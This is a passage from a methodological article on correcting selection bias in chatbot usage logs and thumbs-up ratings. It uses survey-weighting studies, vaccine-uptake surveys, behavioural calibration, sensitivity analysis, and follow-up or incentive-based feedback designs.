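0.005 × 15.8 × 0.5 = 3.9 percentage points

A random sample of about 160 people has a standard error of the same size, so it would be about as informative on this question as the million users. The usual formula for a random sample would give the log a margin of error of 0.1 points, about a fortieth of the actual error. Meng warns that larger datasets make people more confident in wrong conclusions.

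Even a correlation of 0.005 matters when so few people are in the data. Here it means that 0.43% of people who use chatbots for work are in the log, compared with 0.37% of those who don't. The first group is about 17% more likely to be included, which is a modest difference for chatbot data.

Meng found a correlation of about the same size, −0.005, for Trump voters in a large online survey before the 2016 US election. He calculated that with this correlation, an estimate based on answers from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400.

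A larger log reduces the error only if it brings in the kinds of people who were missing. The middle term of the formula shrinks as f grows, so if the log grew to 10 million users and ρ stayed at 0.005, the error would fall to 1.2 points. But if people who use chatbots for work were still 17% more likely to be included, ρ would rise to 0.016 and the error would stay at 3.9 points.

Weighting can lower ρ, which is now the correlation between the outcome and each person's weight, with people outside the data given a weight of zero. But unequal weights also increase the middle term. In the log of 1,000 users, a design effect of 1.76 multiplies that term by √1.76, or 1.33, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation by more than a quarter. In the version with enthusiasts, it lowers the correlation by 63%, so the error falls from 18.4 points to 9.

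An effective sample size can be misleading. The design effect alone gives the same weighted log an effective sample size of 569 people, but its actual error of 9 points corresponds to a sample of about 25.

Researchers cannot calculate ρ from the log alone, because everyone in the log has the same value of R. They need an outside figure for the outcome to calculate ρ with the formula. The result also includes measurement errors, such as conversations that a classifier mislabelled.

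### Large surveys that missed on vaccines

The 2021 US vaccination campaign provided such an outside figure in the official counts of adults who had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with three online surveys, none of which had used the counts in its weights.

| Survey | Respondents | Main weighting variables | Error by mid-May 2021 |
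|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, race, education, state | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some waves, party | 4 points |

The largest survey was the least accurate, and in April its estimate was about as good as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was over 99% smaller than its nominal sample size.

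Part of the Facebook error came from missing weighting variables. People with no more than a high school education were 39% of American adults but only 21% of the weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Household Pulse did weight on education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high.

In a more direct test of how much recruitment matters, Bradley and colleagues weighted the March Axios–Ipsos data only on age and gender, much as the Facebook survey did. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 points for Facebook's in the same period. Because the weights were similar, most of the 9-point gap must come from who took part or how the surveys asked the question. Ipsos recruits its panel at random and lends tablets to people without internet access. Its question was also worded differently,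 which may account for some of the difference.

The official counts had errors, but these were too small to change the conclusion. Even if the counts were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would still have been 14 to 20 points too high. Smaller samples were not always more accurate, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked also missed the official figure.

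The two large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. This can happen even if the same kinds of people keep responding. Getting a vaccine depended largely on eligibility early in 2021 and more on personal choice later, and the people who chose to get vaccinated may also have been more willing to answer surveys. Similarly, if a use such as coding began as a job requirement and later became a matter of personal interest, estimates from chatbot logs could become more biased even if the same kinds of people kept appearing in the logs.

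### More variables help, more respondents don't

In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) at the Pew Research Center tested how much bias weighting can remove from samples of people who had volunteered for online surveys. Three companies each supplied over 10,000 interviews in the summer of 2016. The questionnaire included 24 questions that also appeared in high-quality federal surveys, on subjects from smoking and household size to voting and tablet use.

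The team drew random subsamples of 2,000 to 8,000 people and weighted each in 14 ways, using seven methods with each of two sets of variables. Three of the methods were raking, matching and propensity weighting, and the other four combined these. Matching takes a representative set of profiles and picks the most similar volunteer for each. Propensity weighting estimates how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample. The basic set of variables covered age, sex, race, education and region. The larger set added party, ideology, voter registration and whether a person was an evangelical Christian.

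| Weighting | Average bias over 24 questions |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Raking on demographics | 7.7 points |
| Raking on demographics and politics | 6.3 points |
| Best method tested, with both sets | 6.0 points |

Demographic raking removed less than a tenth of the bias. Adding the political variables removed another 1.4 points, and the best method removed about 30% of the original bias. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 respondents cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias after raking stayed at 6.3 points.

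The extra variables helped most where they were closely related to the question. For political engagement, the average bias was 22.3 points without weights and 10.6 with the larger set of variables. The unweighted samples overestimated turnout in the 2014 elections by 32 points, and the weighted ones by 17. Mercer and colleagues note that some respondents may have said they voted when they hadn't, an error that weights can't correct. For family and personal characteristics, neither set made much difference.

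*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* cites a similar result from a Korean simulation of election polls, in which weighting on region, sex and age barely reduced the bias. These results don't measure the bias in chatbot logs, but they give little reason to expect that weighting on age and gender alone would reduce it much. The Pew team also had an advantage over most chatbot researchers, because its volunteers had answered questions about all the weighting variables.

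In the Pew experiment, more complex methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points on average. But each comparison gave all the methods the same variables, so these comparisons leave out an important advantage of some complex methods, which is that they can use more variables.

Gelman (2007) argues in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* that a model of survey answers should include every variable that affects who takes part, which can create thousands of cells. Age, gender, education and state produced 2,400 cells in an earlier example. Adding five levels of chatbot use would bring the total to 12,000, most of them empty in an ordinary log. Raking could match the extra margin, but it would rely on the log for how chatbot use varies with age, education and state. MRP can include those combinations even when many cells are sparse or empty, but the Pew team did not test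 it.

The reply is sound, but it supports the team's main finding that the variables matter most. A complex model helps because it can use more information about the population. It can't correct for enthusiasm unless someone has measured how common enthusiasts are in the population and can identify them in the log. Behavioural data, such as how often people use a chatbot, are one possible substitute for a direct measure of enthusiasm.

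### When weighting makes an estimate worse

The error of a raw estimate has two parts, one from the wrong mix of cells and one from people who are unusual for their cell. If the two have opposite signs, they partly cancel, and correcting only the mix can leave a larger error than before.

Suppose half of a country's chatbot users have a degree, and 50% of graduates and 20% of the others use the chatbot for work. The true rate of work use is then 35%. In a usage log, 80% of the users are graduates, which pushes the estimate up. But the log also overrepresents people with a lot of free time, so work use in it is only 42% among graduates and 12% among others.

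| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True figure | 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% | 35% |
| Raw log | 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 12% | 36% |
| Weighted log | 0.5 × 42% + 0.5 × 12% | 27% |

The raw log is off by 1 point and the weighted log by 8. The mix of cells in the log added 9 points of error, and differences between the log's users and other people in the same cells subtracted 8. Weighting corrected only the error from the mix. More generally, correct cell weights increase the total error when the two errors have opposite signs and the error from the mix is less than twice as large as the other.

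Weighting increased the bias on the personal finance questions in the Pew experiment. The volunteers were better educated than the public but worse off. For example, the share whose household had received food stamps was 13 points too high. Weighting reduced the influence of graduates, who tend to have higher incomes, so the weighted sample looked even poorer. Adding the political variables made this worse because it reduced the influence of registered voters, who were overrepresented and also tend to be better off. Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a variable that measures people's economic situation more directly.

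Weighting can also make an estimate less precise without changing its bias, if the weighting variables are unrelated to the outcome and only make the weights more unequal. Little and Vartivarian show that weighting on a variable related to the outcome but not to who is in the data improves precision. They therefore advise choosing variables mainly for how well they predict the outcome. If one set of weights is applied to hundreds of topics in a log, it will add only noise to the estimates for some of them.

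A researcher can't tell from the log alone whether the raw or the weighted figure is closer to the truth. Returning to the raw figure because it looks more plausible would be a mistake, since its errors may cancel out this year but not next year. It is better to report both figures and explain which unrecorded differences could raise or lower the estimate.

### Warning signs

Some patterns in the data suggest within-cell bias even without a benchmark survey. One is an estimate that barely changes when the researcher applies the weights. This doesn't show that the estimate is robust, because the weighting variables may be unrelated to the bias. In the Pew experiment, approval of President Obama was 56% after demographic raking, almost the same as without weights. Adding the political variables lowered it to 52%, closer to other polls. In the thumbs example, the approval rate would stay at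 44% after weighting.

A researcher should also compare light and heavy users within the same cell, using the share of each person's conversations that are about work, not whether they ever used the chatbot for work. Suppose that among older people without a degree, work accounts for 30% of the average heavy user's conversations, 20% of a moderate user's and 10% of a light user's. The cell's estimate then depends on the mix of activity levels in the log, which weighting to census margins can't correct. If light users are less likely to be in the log, the estimate is probably too high. Hicke and Tomlinson's results for Bing Copilot suggest that such differences are common.

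For ratings, the equivalent check is to compare people who rate often with people who rate rarely. If approval is much lower among those who have rated only one answer, many of them may click only when something goes wrong. Similar approval in the two groups is only weak evidence against bias, because both exclude people who never rate.

Disagreement between platforms is another sign of bias. Suppose a researcher weights logs from two chatbots to the same margins for all chatbot users. If the share of coding conversations still differs by more than chance would explain, at least one log represents chatbot users in general poorly. The products themselves may cause some of the difference, for instance if one has better coding tools, but that is also a reason not to treat either log as representative of all chatbot use.

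In late March 2021, the Facebook survey's state estimates of willingness to get vaccinated were on average 8.5 points lower than the Household Pulse's, although the questions were almost identical. Even without an official count, this difference was a warning that at least one survey was wrong.

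## Correcting for more than demographics

If the people in a log are unusual for their age and education, a researcher needs information that the census doesn't have. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* warns that few methods exist for samples whose selection depends on the outcome, and that correcting them takes stronger assumptions or more knowledge of how people got into the sample. Surveying people's behaviour and questioning users who gave no feedback can each supply some of that knowledge.

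### Weighting on behaviour

Mobility researchers have tried weighting people by behavior as well as demographics. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (Girardini, Kan and colleagues, 2026) applies a method called BePop, short for Behavioral Population, to the phone locations of about 760,000 people in the Phoenix, Boston and New York metropolitan areas in January and February 2020. The data came from Cuebiq, the company whose records missed short trips in Ohio.

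1. The team took census figures for four age groups and four income groups, which form 16 demographic groups.
2. It took about 13,600 one-day diaries from the American Time Use Survey and marked each half-hour as home, work, another known place such as a shop, or unspecified. An algorithm then sorted the diaries into four profiles: a day spent entirely at home, a day mostly at home with some outings, a plain workday, and a workday with errands.
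3. It picked one day at random for each phone user and found the ten most similar diaries. If at least half of them shared a profile, the user got that profile.
4. It gave each user a weight that combines a demographic factor and a behavioural one:

weight = (N ÷ M) × u × v

N is the area's population and M is the number of phone users. u is the usual demographic weight, computed by IPF. v is a profile's share of the diaries in a demographic group divided by its share of the group's phone users. In Phoenix, workdays with errands should have made up 23.4% of days but were only 13.4% of the phone days that fitted a profile, so those users needed about 1.75 times their original weight. Because v only moves weight between people in the same demographic group, the weighted sample still matches the census.

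BePop brought the phone data 9.7% closer to the time-use survey than no weighting did, and 10.4% closer than demographic weights alone did, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance. Demographic weights alone did not help, since the supplement reports almost the same distances with them as without any weights.

This is weaker evidence against demographic weights than it seems, because the phone data contained no ages or incomes. Girardini and colleagues drew each user's age and income at random from the census figures for the user's neighbourhood. A retired man who stays at home all day was therefore as likely to be labelled a 30-year-old as a commuter in the same neighbourhood. Weights based on such labels can't correct much, and a chatbot study with users' real ages might do better.

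Weights based only on the profiles matched the behaviour in the survey about as well as the full method, but they left the mix of ages and incomes wrong. A researcher who wants results by age or income therefore needs both factors.

### How much the BePop results prove

The targets and the benchmark both came from the time-use survey, so some improvement was guaranteed. The distance fell by 14.8% for time spent in each kind of place, which the profiles describe directly, but by only 0.7% for moves between places, well within the margin of error.

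A better test is the shape of the day, which the team did not use to build the profiles. Home–work–home and home–shop–home have the same shape because both are a single round trip. On this measure, the distance fell by 17%. But the shapes come from the same diaries and describe the same moves that went into the profiles. The team also compared its weighted data with new diaries from May to August 2020 and found no clear improvement in any city, though it had only 51 of these diaries in Phoenix, 49 in Boston and 146 in New York.

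Some of the 90% of the original distance that remains may come from recording errors. If a woman stops at a shop on her way home from work and her phone misses the stop, her day looks like a plain workday. If this happens often, BePop raises the weight of people whose phones recorded their errands, although nobody was missing from the data. The method also gave zero weight to the 16% to 21% of users whose day fitted no profile, mostly because the phone had recorded little of it.

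The weights still changed the results considerably. In New York, they lowered the estimate of how widely people travel by 14% and raised the estimated number of encounters at businesses by 24%. No outside figures exist to check whether these changes made the estimates more accurate.

Travel surveys correct separately for differences in how trips are recorded. RSG's *Round 2 Weighting* describes one such correction for a Seattle-area survey in which people could report their travel through an app, online or by phone. Among otherwise similar people, the odds of reporting a trip to work or school, rather than no trip, were about 47% lower online than in the app. RSG therefore predicts what everyone would have reported in the app and uses the predictions as weighting targets. This needs no outside survey, but it assumes that the app records travel accurately and that people who choose it travel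 like similar people who don't. A chatbot study could do the same if it had complete histories for some users and incomplete ones for others.

### A chatbot version

For chatbots, the profiles could describe how often people use them and what for. A researcher would ask about both in a survey of the general population and use the answers to compute v within each age and education group.

In the log of 1,000 users, technology enthusiasts made up half of every cell but only 20% of the population, which left the weighted estimate of work use 9 points too high. No survey in the example counts enthusiasts, but suppose one asks about daily use. If 80% of enthusiasts and 20% of other people use a chatbot daily, daily users are 32% of the population and 50% of the log. The behavioural factors are then

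daily users: 32% ÷ 50% = 0.64

everyone else: 68% ÷ 50% = 1.36

Before the adjustment for daily use, a user aged 40 or over without a degree had a weight of 3.37. The adjustment lowers that weight to 2.16 for those who use the chatbot daily and raises it to 4.58 for those who don't. Enthusiasts then make up 39% of the weighted log, and the estimate of work use falls from 38.6% to 35.4%. The true figure is 29.6%, so the adjustment removes about a third of the remaining error. The rest stays because daily use is an imperfect sign of enthusiasm.

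Pew's survey provides a margin for frequency of use among American chatbot users, but it covers all chatbots, while a log usually covers one. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a week and Gemini every day would look like a light user in a ChatGPT log. It is safer to ask the people in the log the same question the survey asked. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) shows that this is practical. Its 300 participants donated their ChatGPT histories and then answered a survey on how often they use chatbots, what they mainly use ChatGPT for, and their demographics.

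A log weighted to match a survey on users' main purpose can no longer provide its own estimate of how common each purpose is. If 30% of users in the survey mainly use chatbots for work, the weighted log will also show 30%. It could still show which tasks these people bring to the chatbot.

Small cells are another limit. Phoenix had about 2,000 diaries for 64 combinations of demographic group and profile, or roughly 31 each. Pew's February 2026 survey included about 2,500 chatbot users, so it could support a similar number of cells but not many more. A chatbot study also shouldn't copy BePop's rule of giving zero weight to people who fit no profile, since they may be using chatbots in ways the survey didn't ask about.

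### Modelling who leaves a rating

Behavioural margins don't solve the problem with ratings, because dissatisfied users may click more often than satisfied users of the same age, education and habits. Morandi and Viswanathan, two researchers at Cisco, tried to model the clicking directly in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026).

The researchers started with 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored every answer. They counted a score of 7 or more out of 10 as satisfactory, so 62.5% of the answers passed. An algorithm sorted the prompts into 18 topics, and the researchers dropped the 49% of answers that fitted none, which left 10,232.

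They then simulated the users. In each topic, between 2% and 12% of satisfied users left a rating, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave one. The ratings were always truthful.

| Method | Estimated share satisfactory | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels | 62.5% | |
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26% | |
| Inverse probability weighting | 38% | |
| Model with vague priors | 30% | 14–53% |
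| Model with priors on response rates | 55% | 38–72% |

Inverse probability weighting, here based on each topic's response rate, restores the right mix of topics, but dissatisfied users remain over-represented within each one.

The two models in the table also estimate how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. They differ in their priors, the values considered plausible before the data are used. The better model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to leave one. Both assumptions were loose. For the second, ratios from roughly 1.4 to 4.6 fell within one standard deviation.

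### Why the ratings alone can't give the answer

Suppose people receive 1,000 answers on one topic and leave 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If q is the share of answers that satisfy them, and r₊ and r₋ are the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, then

thumbs-up ÷ answers = q × r₊ = 4%

thumbs-down ÷ answers = (1 − q) × r₋ = 6%

These are two equations with three unknowns, and very different chatbots fit them equally well.

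| Satisfied users (q) | Response when satisfied (r₊) | Response when dissatisfied (r₋) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% | 12% |
| 80% | 5% | 30% |

All three rows produce exactly 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Even unlimited data of this kind would not determine q, so statisticians say that q is not identified. Adding topics doesn't help, because each adds two counts and three unknowns.

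One more fact would determine q, the true share of satisfied users. If dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to respond, the true odds of satisfaction are 2.5 × 40 ÷ 60, or 1.67, and q is 62.5%. If instead we know that 7% of satisfied users respond, q is 4% ÷ 7%, or 57%. If a researcher has both assumptions and they imply very different values of q, at least one of them is wrong.

The model's success therefore depends on its priors. The simulation favoured the model because satisfied users' response rates averaged 7%, exactly where the prior was centred. When Morandi and Viswanathan simulated users who responded equally often whether or not they were satisfied, the model was off by 12.5 points because its priors assumed a bias that wasn't there. Inverse probability weighting was off by only 0.2 points, and the raw share by 2.5.

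The researchers say that a company can set the priors from its own counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down by assuming that half of the answers are satisfactory. In the example, this gives a response rate of 8% for satisfied users and a ratio of 1.5. Putting these numbers back into the equations returns the assumed q = 50%, as it would with any counts. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that the priors are wide enough to allow for a wrong guess, but the width of the interval and much of the estimate still come from the guess. A true figure of 62.5% is also close enough to half that the problem is hard to see, so a chatbot that satisfies 90% of its users would be a harder test.

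A model can fit the ratings well and still give a wrong estimate. A simpler model that ignored the difference between satisfied and dissatisfied users predicted the counts almost as well as the best model, but its estimate was 26 points too low.

The researchers invented the clicking behaviour and used GPT-4's quality labels, so the experiment also doesn't show how real users decide when to click or whether they would agree with those labels.

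The better model's interval runs from 38% to 72%, even with about 1,700 simulated ratings. Asking the users who received 30 randomly chosen answers whether they were satisfied would give an interval about as narrow, if all 30 replied. Outside evidence on even a few users who left no rating would improve the estimate far more than another thousand voluntary ratings.

### How strong would the hidden bias have to be?

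When no outside evidence is available, a researcher can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how large a hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a version for causal claims that any reader can run with only the published estimate and its confidence interval.

For a weighted log, the simplest version uses the formula from the enthusiast example:

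bias = (trait's share of the weighted log − its share of the population) × difference in behaviour

Suppose a researcher uses the 38.6% estimate to claim that more than a third of adults use the chatbot for work. A bias of 5.3 points would overturn the claim. If people with the hidden trait are 30 points more likely to use the chatbot for work, the trait has to be over-represented by 18 points to produce that bias, or by 53 points if they are only 10 points more likely.

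The researcher can judge whether a hidden trait is likely to be over-represented by 18 points by looking at the traits the log does record. Before weighting, graduates were over-represented by 20 points and people under 40 by 30. A hidden trait could easily be as unbalanced as these, which would be enough to overturn the claim. A claim that more than a tenth of adults use the chatbot for work would survive, because overturning it would take an over-representation of 95 points.

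The calculation becomes more precise if the people in the log have answered a question about the trait, even if the trait's share of the population is unknown. Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, suggest adding the trait to the raking with an assumed population share, then repeating the raking for every plausible share. If half of the log's users call themselves enthusiasts, the claim about a third of adults holds only if enthusiasts are at least 32% of the population.

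They tried this on a poll of Michigan voters before the 2020 US presidential election. About 67% of the weighted sample said they were following the election very closely, which raised the worry that the poll included too many politically engaged people. Changing the assumed share of voters following it that closely from 0% to 100% hardly changed Joe Biden's estimated lead, because the other weighting variables, which included party, already accounted for the link between interest and vote.

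For traits that nobody has measured, Hartman and Huang derive a more general formula:

bias = ρ × √(variance of the outcome × variance of the weights × R² ÷ (1 − R²))

The ideal weights are those a researcher would compute if the trait were known. R² is the share of their variation that the actual weights don't explain, and ρ is the correlation between the errors in the actual weights and the outcome. If either is zero, there is no bias, and a negative ρ means the estimate is too low. The researcher can calculate the two variances from the data and try different values for R² and ρ.

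The robustness value summarizes the result in one number. It is the value at which R² and ρ² are equal and the bias is just large enough to overturn the conclusion. It was 0.11 for Biden's lead of 4.6 points in Michigan and 0.01 for Donald Trump's lead of 0.4 points in North Carolina. Both candidates went on to win those states, so a conclusion with a low robustness value is easy to overturn but not necessarily wrong.

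The claim that more than a third of adults use the chatbot for work also has a robustness value of 0.11. The claim can be false even when one of the two quantities is below that value. In the enthusiast example, ρ² is only 0.05, but R² is 0.45 and the claim is false. A trait weakly related to the outcome can still bias the estimate badly if the log is unbalanced enough on it.

### Asking a random sample for ratings

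A chatbot company can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing whom to ask for feedback. It could show a short question, such as "Did this answer help?", after a random 1% of answers. Many users would ignore it, but the company would know whom it had asked, and a far larger share of them should respond than click a thumbs button unprompted.

The company can test whether users who ignore the question differ from those who answer it by randomly varying how hard it tries to get a response. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied. One group of 1,000 gets a plain request, which 20% of satisfied and 40% of dissatisfied users answer. Another 1,000 are also offered a small reward, which raises those rates to 50% and 65%.

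| Request | Positive | Negative | Response rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 160 | 80 | 24% | 67% |
| With reward | 400 | 130 | 53% | 75% |

People were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should be equally satisfied on average. Apart from random error, the 9-point gap must therefore come from differences in who responded. The gap suggests that silent users are more satisfied than those who respond to a plain request, and that the true figure is above 75%. Without further assumptions, the second group shows only that the figure lies between 40% and 87%, since the 470 people who didn't respond could all be dissatisfied or all satisfied.

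A statistical model can narrow this range. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) did so in a survey of professors that randomly assigned each invitation to one of four incentive conditions (including a gift-card lottery and a vote on which charities would receive a donation) and one of three reminder schedules. It then applied a method by the economist James Heckman, which models people's chance of responding together with their answers and allows unmeasured influences on the two to be related.

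This works only if the reward changes who answers and not what they say. Users who have just been paid might answer more generously, and then the 9-point gap would partly reflect gratitude. A reward can also attract some kinds of people more than others. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) analyses an American election survey in which visible cash seemed to raise response rates more among men than among women. The company should therefore apply demographic weights within each group before comparing the groups.

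### Following up silent users

Sending a second request to people who ignored the first also provides information about those who never respond. Li and colleagues tested this idea on a question with a known answer, how many eligible Americans voted in 2020. Of the 3,892 people in their analysis, 1,312 returned the first questionnaire they got by mail, 495 returned a later one, and 2,085 never responded.

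| Estimate | Turnout |
|---|---|
| Official figure | 66.4% |
| All respondents | 86.2% |
| Adjusted for demographics | 80.6% |
| Silent people assumed to resemble late respondents | 84.2% |
| Follow-up model | 66.5% (54.8–78.1%) |

Turnout was 87.9% among people who answered the first mailing and 81.9% among those who answered later. For the overall rate to match the official figure, turnout must have been about 42% among those who never answered. Assuming that people who never answered resemble late respondents therefore misses most of the bias.

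The follow-up model assumes that voting has the same effect on people's willingness to respond in both rounds. This solves the counting problem from the ratings example. One request gives two counts and leaves three unknowns. A second request adds two counts but only one unknown, the general response rate in that round, making four counts and four unknowns.

For a chatbot, suppose a company asks the recipients of 10,000 answers whether they were satisfied, then asks the silent ones again.

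| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1,600 | 1,000 | 62% |
| Second request | 640 | 308 | 68% |
| Never answered (estimated) | 5,760 | 692 | 89% |
| All | 8,000 | 2,000 | 80% |

The last two rows give the only solution in which a dissatisfied user's odds of responding are the same multiple of a satisfied user's odds in both rounds, in this case 4. If the angriest users had all responded to the first request, the multiple might be only 2 in the second round. About 182 dissatisfied users would then answer the second request, and the same calculation would put satisfaction at 87%, which is 7 points too high but still closer to the truth than the 65% among everyone who responded.

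The turnout result is impressive, but the closeness of 66.5% and 66.4% overstates its precision. The estimate's interval is 23 points wide, and other versions of the model gave estimates from 61% to 73%. Some respondents may also have said they voted when they hadn't. If so, a perfect correction for nonresponse would have given an estimate above the official figure, and the close match is partly luck.

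Some studies use signs of reluctance in people who did respond instead of making a second request. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) applies such a method to American election surveys. The estimated correlation between selection and answers ranged from essentially zero to about 0.5, so a correction that suits one question may not suit another.

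A chatbot company should send its second request for feedback soon after the first and show the chatbot's answer again, because people may forget what they thought of it. A third request would let the company check its estimate, since the second and third rounds should give about the same result as the first and second.

### Recruiting log donors from a random panel

The equivalent for logs is to start with a random sample of the population and ask those people for their chat histories. An existing panel, such as the Ipsos one described earlier, could supply the sample. No one appears to have published a collection of chatbot histories from such a panel.

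Existing collections mostly start with volunteers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) apparently uses the same crowdworkers' histories as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, but it excludes the tenth of users who had sent the fewest messages, so it provides even less information about light users.

Evidence is mixed on how people who donate their chats differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who shared their chats from Character.AI, a site for talking to AI characters, with participants who didn't. People who were single, had used chatbots for longer or disclosed more to them were more likely to donate, while heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to. A study of companionship and well-being based only on the donated chats would therefore have a skewed sample. The researchers applied Heckman's method, but their model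 predicted donation from demographics and usage, which may also affect well-being. Randomly assigning an incentive to donate would have made the correction more credible.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found hardly any difference in ChatGPT usage between 425 people who donated their records from Prolific and 342 who did not. The donors had a median of 0.252 conversations a day and the non-donors 0.259. But everyone in both groups had already donated a ChatGPT history, so people who would never share a chat log were missing from the comparison.

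A random panel would include those people, at least as survey respondents. Suppose 5,000 panel members answer questions about AI, 49% of them use chatbots, and a fifth of those users donate their chat histories. The researcher gets 490 histories, enough for a margin of error of about 4 points before weighting. The survey also shows how often the other 1,960 users say they use chatbots and for what. If 45% of donors but 30% of the other users say they use a chatbot for work, the researcher can weight the donors to match all 2,450 users on work use.

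This correction doesn't help if people refuse because of what is in their chats. Someone who has asked about an illness may decline for that reason, and the panel's answers would show this only if the survey asked about health. Letting donors delete sensitive conversations first, as *The Rise of AI Companions* did, may persuade more people to take part but makes sensitive topics look rarer than they are. The researcher can ask donors how many conversations they removed and on what topics.

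### What each method needs

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural weights | A population survey of chatbot use, and the same measures for people in the log | People with the same demographics and habits are alike on the outcome | The estimate stays far from a second survey that supplied no targets |
| Model of who rates | Rating counts by topic, and outside evidence on response rates | The assumed response rates are roughly right | The estimate moves whenever the assumed rates do |
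| Sensitivity analysis | The weighted estimate and a plausible range for the hidden difference | The true difference lies within that range | An imbalance no larger than the known ones overturns the conclusion |
| Random rating requests | Permission to prompt random users, with varied incentives | Incentives change who answers, not what they say | People give different answers about the same thing when paid |
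| Follow-up requests | A record of who answered each request | Satisfaction affects response equally in both rounds | A third request gives a different estimate |
| Donation from a random panel | Survey answers from donors and refusers | Weighted donors have the same kinds of chats as refusers | Weighted donors still differ from the panel on answers left out of the weights |

Outside researchers can run a sensitivity analysis on any published estimate, and they can use behavioural weights if they have records for individual users. Only the company that runs a chatbot can prompt a random sample of its users or record who ignored a request. Researchers with enough money and the panel members' consent can run a panel study without the company's cooperation, as long as users can download their own histories.
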